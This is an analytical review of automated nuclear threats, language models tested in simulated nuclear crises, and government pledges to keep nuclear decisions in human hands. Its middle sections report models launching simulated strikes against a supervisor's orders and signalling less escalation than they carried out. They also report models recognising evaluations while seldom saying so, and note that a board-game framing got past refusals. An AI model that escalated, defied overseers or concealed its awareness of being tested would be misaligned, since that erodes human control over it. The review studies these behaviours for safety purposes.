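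A supporter could answer that people fail too, and that deterrence prevents wars that would kill far more people than any plausible accident. That is a fair argument for deterrence in general, but it would justify automation only if some enemy doubted American retaliation enough to attack, and would stop doubting once a computer was in charge. Very few scholars favour automating nuclear use, and even the relative optimists in Schwartz and Horowitz's review see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

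### Three experiments on automated threats

Automation might also help an aggressor. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited prize is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer would not take that into account unless someone programmed it to. Handing it the decision could therefore make the threat more believable, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

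Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically once its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was on.

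| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Comparison | Each person judged one of the two threats | Same | Each MP judged both |
| Wording | States who makes the final decision, Putin or a computer | Leaves that sentence out | Leaves that sentence out |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher if automated | Higher | 39.1% automated, 38.5% not; no significant difference |
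| Support for defying the threat | Lower if automated | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | 13 points higher if automated | Higher | 28.2% automated, 26.3% not; no significant difference |

In both studies, the public found the automated threat more believable than the ordinary one, but the effect on whether people wanted to defy it was less consistent. In the first study, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. The second study removed the starker wording, and the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

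The oddest result came from the MPs, who thought the two threats about equally likely to be carried out but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact, and the difference could also be due to chance. Nine points among 117 people is about ten MPs. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports the same difference as 0.18 on a seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04. A note there suggests that the test was for a difference in one direction only. If so, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

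The earlier version also shows that automating a threat affected MPs' estimates less than making it explicit. After a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised the figure by about four points, and automating the threat added less than one more.

MPs' estimate of the chance of a launch is another reason to doubt that they took the scenario at face value. If an automatic system was on and NATO crossed the line, a launch should have been close to certain unless the system failed, but MPs put the chance at 39 per cent. They presumably doubted that Putin had given up control, whatever the intelligence agencies said. A real government would have even more room for doubt, since no agency could easily confirm what a program in a Russian bunker would do.

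### A believable threat and a safe system

These experiments measured whether people believed a threat, not whether the machine behind it would work. The public thought automated weapons more likely to go off by accident, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear might itself persuade a target to back down. A leader might therefore gain from a system that looked dangerous. The trigger in the scenario was in fact dangerous, because strike aircraft deploy far more often than nuclear weapons explode, and a misread exercise could set it off. An override would make the system safer, but if the target knew about it, the threat would become an ordinary one again.

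The Soviet Union did not use Perimeter to coerce other states. It kept the system secret, and a state cannot be coerced by a threat it does not know about. Secrecy suited a system meant to reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz call it fundamentally defensive. A state that wanted to coerce others would have to publicize its system, perhaps with a public test.

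A survey cannot show what governments would do next. Participants spent a few minutes on an invented crisis, with no allies to consult and no lives at stake. MPs do not command British forces, and a prime minister would have classified advice and could negotiate, bluff or look for a way to disable the system. Nobody asked Russian leaders whether they would be willing to switch on such a system. The long-term drawbacks for the side making the threat are also uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to increase support for military spending, but found no significant effect compared with an ordinary nuclear threat.

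A real exchange in the summer of 2025 went differently from the scenario. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, invoked the Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev was posting on social media and had not declared any system active, so the episode is a poor test of the theory. But it does show that a leader can answer such a threat by moving nuclear forces, a response the survey did not offer its participants.

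## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models as leaders and as advisers in simulated nuclear crises, and the results seem to conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders and found that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on crises. Both studies included OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

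### How the tests work

A test begins with a written prompt that gives the model a role, such as president or adviser, and describes the rivals, the stakes and what has happened so far. The model then picks from a list of permitted actions or writes its own move. In a game of several turns, a program usually works out the consequences, and a scoring rule determines who is winning. A test made of single questions has no score, and the researchers count how often the model picks each answer.

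Researchers also have to ask each question repeatedly, because a language model generates words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a researcher who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Asking five times reduces that chance to 33 per cent.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, act as decision-makers for invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz report that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most took violent or nuclear actions, though rarely. A policy brief by Rivera's team for HAI, Stanford's AI institute, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

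Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated US-China crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario, but the game had no nuclear options. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, and Fujimoto and Benz write that stronger reasoning did not remove the danger and that models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

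### Models as leaders

Payne's tournament consisted of 21 games between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model led an invented superpower that loosely resembled the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and the other a much larger army. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a value of up to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

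| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other two models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched announcements | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |

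The percentages for nuclear actions cover 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used nuclear weapons in all eight appearances and won six. If the appearances were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in nuclear use about three times in 1,000.

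The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, however, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. One prompt included a warning of an imminent enemy strike and the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action." The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about a dispute over mineral rights, which did not mention nuclear weapons. Whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in this scenario.

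In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The scoring rules may explain this result, which Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions' values, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession could therefore gain territory only if the opponent conceded even more. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The models did not see the actions' values, but they saw the outcome of every turn and could learn from it.

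The 95 per cent figure may include a few games in which there was no nuclear explosion. Payne counts any action valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of those actions are threats. Claude chose one of them on the grounds that it meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the game's accident rule raised to the maximum. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that the rise was accidental. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from the two-to-one result and criticises the rule's design. The ratio can't be applied to real wars, because Payne chose the accident rates. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent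 chance of an accident, 20 of them have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one, and accidents happened in 86 per cent of his games.

### Models as advisers

Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model that plays a leader is therefore a poor match for the uses General Cotton described, in which software prepares information and options for people. Jensen and colleagues came closer to those uses by telling each model it was an adviser and asking it to recommend one course of action.

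Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or war and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them. The team varied the country receiving the advice and added sentences that increased the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

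In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The rate at which models chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent, and Claude never did. All eight models chose the nuclear options less often than the 40 per cent expected from random choice, but Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem more normal.

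The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. An officer who disliked DeepSeek's first answer could ask again and have a fair chance of getting a different one. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

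The models' choices depended heavily on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect countries' real doctrines. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described an existential threat and suggested a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

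Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against joining arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models almost no strategic reason for caution. Each model advised Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, on the last move of a board game about an invented resource. A launch would destroy the opponent and win at once, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each scenario 30 times per model in each of four languages. The table gives the share of runs in which the model chose to launch:

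| Model | Alpha losing, English | Sides level, English | Alpha winning, English | Alpha winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
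| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

When Alpha was winning, it would have won without launching. Four models still launched every time in English, while the three Claude models and Gemini Pro often or always refrained. The models that did not always launch in English launched less often in Japanese, except for Gemini Flash.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered. With the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37 per cent when instructed to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but this is a conjecture, since no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

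Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40 per cent with the ordinary English prompt to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to think and write its analysis in English. This less exotic result may matter more to a military staff, because the added instruction looks purely administrative.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 is the only model that appears in all three 2026 studies under the same name and number. Its results show how much depends on the test:

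| Test | Role | What the prompt asked for | What nuclear use achieved in the test | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser, one decision | A recommended course of action | Nothing, as the test ended there | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader, up to 40 turns | Success in a long rivalry | Territory, at the cost of damaged forces | 1 of 6 appearances |
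| Payne, deadline | Leader, limit of 12 to 20 turns | Success before time ran out | The same | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser, last move | A win | Immediate victory without retaliation | 100% of runs |

The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, a fixed tendency to escalate or hold back cannot explain their range.

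Models may escalate because of the text they learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, while relatively few authors have written about how to accept defeat or stop a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible and fits the effect of reasoning in Japanese, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different writings about strategy.

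Later training, in which companies adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, may also matter. Payne suspects it gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could override. GPT-5.2 did stop short of full nuclear war whenever the choice was its own. Payne accepts he cannot prove the cause without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

The evidence that instructions matter is more direct. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game in which language models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons against each other only when League and Dawson told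 the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat this as a hypothesis.

The list of actions may also make models more likely to choose force. Four of the five options that Jensen and colleagues offered in a crisis involved a threat or an attack. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Most resembled a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list therefore leaves out some of the caution that a model might express in its own words.

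The remaining possibility is that models escalate because they have calculated that it gives them an advantage. Payne gives the best evidence for this. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range of escalation it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases. That pattern would help a player who wanted to build trust and then exploit it. But League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. The model seems to have been repeating history, and a nuclear crisis that resembled the Cold War could prompt similar repetition.

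Strategic reasoning and obedience to the rules are hard to tell apart in these tests, because the rules often made escalation the winning strategy. A model told to win Touchent's game has a sound reason to launch if winning is all it considers. League and Dawson propose separating some of the causes of escalation by running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it has a list of actions and whether it has a set goal. This experiment would be inexpensive and should be done before anyone makes a general claim that language models are warlike.

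### Limits of the simulations

A model has no family, city or career to lose, and Payne suggests that people avoid nuclear war partly out of fear, which a model may not share. But human players also know that nothing real is at stake in a simulation, and League and Dawson note that wargames encourage people to act more than they would in life. Comparing Payne's 95 per cent with the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore biased against the models. A fair comparison would use people playing the same game under the same scoring rule, but Payne had no human players. Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers either, so the Lamparth study is unusual in having a human baseline.

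The scenarios also leave out most of what a real leader could do. Jensen and colleagues say the missing options include consulting allies, sending private signals and asking for more information. In Touchent's game, no other country reacts to the destruction of Alpha's opponent. These simplifications help researchers isolate a cause, but they remove many of the reasons for waiting.

A further difficulty is that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites British government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Opus 4.6 was one of the more restrained models in Touchent's study, whose prompt called the exercise an academic game.

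A model's awareness that it is in a simulation or test could bias results in either direction. A model that treats a crisis as a game may launch because the rules reward it, while one that detects a safety test may choose the answer its developers would approve of. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore not reveal which of these has happened.

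Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, so Touchent used a board game instead. The published launch rates therefore measure how models behave once the framing has got around a safeguard. They are more informative about a military system that lacks the safeguard than about the commercial product.

These findings also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected. Better models may follow instructions more faithfully, but that would not help if they are told to win at any cost.

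### Uses in wargames and staff training

The strongest argument for using models to play wargames is that human games are slow and expensive. League and Dawson estimate that models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. A researcher can also change one sentence and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with officers because they remember the last game. These are considerable advantages for studying nuclear war, since there is no real case to study.

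However, repeating a game does not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred readings will be precise and wrong. Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders would. They are right about today's crises, in which people decide. But, as League and Dawson reply, if leaders come to rely on advice from models, wargames should also study how those models behave.

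Panda and Reddie see more value in models that support human players. A model could write intelligence updates between rounds, prepare answers to players' likely questions, suggest how an enemy might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' actions did not match their stated reasons. A mistake in any of these jobs would spoil an exercise rather than start a war, and the organisers could catch many of them. Suggesting the enemy's responses needs the most care, because the nuclear-option rate for North Korea was three times that for the United States. A staff that trained against such a model might learn to expect nuclear threats that North Korea's leaders would not make.

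Models can also give officers practice in disagreeing with a machine. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise at the US Army War College on 1 July 2025 in which Army strategists drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Neither the strategists nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about matters for which they have no precedent. One exercise is too little evidence for that, especially since the people made the same omission, but it does show that the model did not make up for what they missed.

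Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem themselves before consulting a model, and that training deliberately make models fail so that staff see the models' limits. Both are sensible precautions against automation bias, and wargames are a low-risk way to try them.

### What a test of advice would need to measure

None of the 2026 studies measured how people respond to a model's advice. Officers can reject a warlike recommendation, in which case it does little harm, or be misled by a cautious one that leaves out an important fact. A proper test would give the same crisis to teams with and without a model and compare their final decisions. Some teams should receive advice with a planted error, such as failing to mention a limit on resources.

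The comparison should include the options a team considered as well as the one it chose. A model might never recommend a nuclear strike but include a nuclear threat in every list of options, which could make such threats seem routine. Researchers would also need to rerun each crisis with slightly different wording, because a staff officer would write the prompt under pressure and would not know which phrases affect the output.

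Such experiments would need many participants. If 10 per cent of teams would recommend a nuclear threat without a model and 20 per cent with one, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With four officers to a team, that is 1,600 people, many more than have the relevant experience. Researchers could first establish some of the effects using simpler tasks with individual officers, then test the most worrying ones with full teams.

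The test should also use the system that officers would have. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. League and Dawson recommend storing the model locally so that its supplier cannot change it during a study. Local storage would also allow classified scenarios, but the most advanced models may not be available in that form, so the version that researchers test could differ from the one a commander consults. Every update to the commander's version would require repeating at least part of the test.

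## The commitment to keep nuclear decisions in human hands

Most of the promises governments have made about AI and nuclear weapons concern only the final order, so a military staff that let a language model draft its options would break very few of them. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. They differ on how much of the preceding work they have promised to control, and their statements give outsiders no way to check whether they keep their promises.

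### Who has promised what

The United States has the most broadly worded commitment of any nuclear power, covering the information behind a decision as well as the decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made this commitment, and General Cotton repeated it in his 2025 Senate testimony. France and Britain have a similar policy of human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", wording that appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23.

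The American understanding with China is narrower. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their governments would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and its wording would allow both countries to delegate every step before the decision to software.

The Trump administration has said it will keep the American pledge. A senior defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that department policy still required a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the Post report as carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also quotes the official as saying that no policy under consideration would give AI this decision. The official did not mention the actions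 that inform the decision, but this is weak evidence that the Pentagon has narrowed its promise, because one sentence to a newspaper may have been shorthand for the fuller policy.

Congress has put part of the commitment into law in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a clause of the annual defence act. The clause begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, that AI could help secure warning networks and make planning more efficient. It then states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that a message comes from the command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress attached no test, reporting duty, spending limit or penalty. Unlike a posture review, the clause will outlast a change of president, but it gives a court or an auditor very little to enforce.

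The next year's act dealt with military AI more generally. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards and policies for its use of AI. One provision creates a steering committee of senior officials.

In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly took note of American, Chinese, French and British statements on keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, but it cited no comparable statement from Russia. Russia objected that the Assembly should not discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

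### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the resolution, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the Central African Republic joined the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

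In a nonbinding resolution, the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of whole nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear states to publish policies to that effect and to rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The resolution's only firm procedural result was to put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

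Britain and France thus voted against a text that quotes their own policy with approval. They and the United States said that it failed to reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. They have a point, since the Assembly mentioned opportunities for AI only in verifying disarmament and in reducing nuclear risk in other ways that support disarmament. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how much nuclear states disclose. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that nuclear powers also wanted to keep even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct.

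The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that on the same day the committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, warning of a "global governance regime" that would centralise control over a critical technology.

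A year later, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, also called for human control at a conference that ended on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) says the same divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits resolution 80/23, as do rivalry and uneven commitments.

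### A human order built on software's choices

The narrow promises require little, as a hypothetical example shows. During a crisis, a fault makes one satellite record 40 faint tracks in ten minutes. A machine-learning filter rejects 38 as clutter and passes on the two that look most like missiles. Fusion software then matches those two with radar returns from falling debris, which appears to satisfy the two-sensor rule.

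A forecasting program combines the warning with reports of a recent mobilisation and estimates a 70 per cent chance of a larger attack within the hour. A planning tool generates 200 responses, scores them by how many American missiles could still be used, and displays the best three. It omits the option of waiting for more data, which scores badly because the silos might be hit. The president studies the three options for six minutes, questions an adviser, picks the least destructive and confirms the order with the codes on the card.

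Nobody forced the president to make the decision, and no machine launched a weapon. But the filter kept 40 faint tracks off the screen, and an experienced officer who saw them all appear at once would probably have suspected a faulty satellite. The president also never rejected the option of waiting, because nobody presented it.

| Wording | Form | Does the chain comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Yes |
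| Section 1638: positive human actions in executing the president's decision | Statement of policy in a law | Yes |
| Pentagon, February 2026: human in the loop on whether to use nuclear weapons | Department policy | Yes |
| US in 2022 and 2025, France and Britain: also covers actions critical to informing the decision | Government policy | Unclear |
| Resolution 80/23: human control and oversight of the whole command system | Non-binding resolution | Doubtful |

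The broader American wording should cover this chain, since few actions inform a president more than choosing which tracks count as a warning. Whether it does depends on two undefined terms, "critical" and "human in the loop". A lawyer could argue that filtering clutter is routine data processing and therefore not "critical". Or the Pentagon could say that a human was in the loop because the watch officer acknowledged the two tracks, even though the officer had no way to find the other 38.

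This ambiguity matters more as the military uses more AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. The remark describes work that informs commanders, but it doesn't establish that AI is used in warning or launch orders, since STRATCOM does much else.

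In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that human control is an insufficient standard, because it is unclear what would make that control meaningful if leaders rely on assessments that AI produced, or have so little time that they must. This is correct but incomplete, since presidents have always depended on assessments that others prepared and cannot inspect every analyst's reasoning. Control would depend on whether somebody in the process can notice a mistake.

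The share of errors that human reviewers catch can be measured. Suppose the warning, the forecast and the options each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious software error, and a person reviews each of them. If reviewers catch 10 per cent of the errors, the chance that at least one reaches the president is about 2.7 per cent. If they catch 90 per cent, it is about 0.3 per cent. Both cases have a human in the loop at all three points, but the first lets through nine times as many errors. A promise that specified a catch rate would be far more informative than any of the wordings in the table.

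### Testing tools and reviewing systems

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, comes close to proposing such a measure. It would have STRATCOM, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two policy offices write a common procedure for judging AI in nuclear work. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts when given realistic, possibly classified data. They would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, and would try to corrupt or deceive it as an adversary might. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply the procedure.

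The memo also proposes giving DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements and trade-offs for the nuclear force. The council has no members who specialise in AI, so without these seats it might learn of a poor test result only after the money had been spent.

The test of tired operators is the most valuable part, because it examines the person and the software together. Cleared auditors could check compliance by comparing the tested version with the one in service and reading the test records. Secrecy is not much of an obstacle, since congressional auditors already examine missile warning. The larger weakness is that STRATCOM would help write the procedure, apply it and use the product. The memo sets no pass mark, so a commander who wanted a faster tool could accept a bad score. The Space Development Agency habitually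 launches satellites before finishing their tests, which suggests that this could easily happen.

Outside reviewers would have less reason to be lenient. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, comprehensive and independent examinations of how its nuclear systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The group argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test what they install.

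This kind of review could examine everything that feeds into a decision, including intelligence databases and cyber tools that no nuclear office owns. The failures before the Minab strike lay partly in such a database. Legislators could require the government to publish how many recommendations the reviewers made and how many it had carried out, without revealing what they were. But a review every five years would examine only one in 60 versions of software that changes monthly. It would work better if certain changes, such as retraining the warning filter, automatically triggered another review.

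Governments would also choose their own reviewers, because only people with the highest clearances could do the work. A government that wanted reassurance more than criticism could find enough sympathetic experts to fill the review. In Russia or China, where no independent legislature could demand the findings, a review might still help the leadership but would do little to reassure anyone else.

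### A channel without AI and a published test

Keeping one warning channel free of learned models takes no tool away from the military, so the objection that restrictions sacrifice military advantage is weaker here than for most restrictions. Compliance would be easy to check within a country. Inspectors could order a drill without notice, switch off every learned model on an isolated copy of the system, and see whether the crew still reached a sound assessment in time. A channel that exists on paper but nobody has practised using would fail the drill. A rival country could not watch the drill and would have no strong reason to believe a report of it.

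Common testing standards among the nuclear powers would fill the gap that Sylvia Mishra identified, but publishing detailed test conditions could reveal to an enemy where a system is likely to fail. For example, if a standard required correct results with up to three radars jammed, an attacker might jam four.

States could publish their test method and keep the test conditions and scores secret. A government might say that it gives warning crews deliberately false AI assessments twice a year, that assessors outside the operating command grade the results, and that it withdraws a tool if crews fail to catch more than a set share of the false assessments. This would reveal nothing about radars. It would also give states something specific to report under resolution 80/23, which asks them to inform international forums voluntarily about how they keep control, "without prejudice to national security".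 Each government would still decide what that phrase allows it to withhold.

### Promises between rivals

Arms control has usually dealt with things that inspectors can count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a program's weights, and an inspector who read the code would not know if it was changed the next day. Talks on software would also start at a bad time, because New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired early in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. The two countries now have no agreement even on counting weapons, which is much easier.

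An article in Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The most practical ones would concern procedures. Rivals could agree on which steps need a person, show visiting officers a mock-up in which a launch order cannot proceed without manual action, or announce in advance exercises in which software directs the dispersal of forces. Visiting officers could not tell from the mock-up whether the real system worked the same way. Announced exercises are easier to confirm, because satellites would show whether bombers moved on the stated day.

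Most leaders would gain little by breaking the narrowest promise, which is to keep the launch decision in human hands. A president or general secretary who gave a computer the power to launch would lose the most important decision in the state, so the pledge mostly commits leaders to what they already want. The exception is a government so afraid of losing its leaders that it considers an automatic system. Governments have more reason to break a promise to keep humans in control of the information behind the decision, because doing so could give them an advantage in speed and nobody outside would see the breach.

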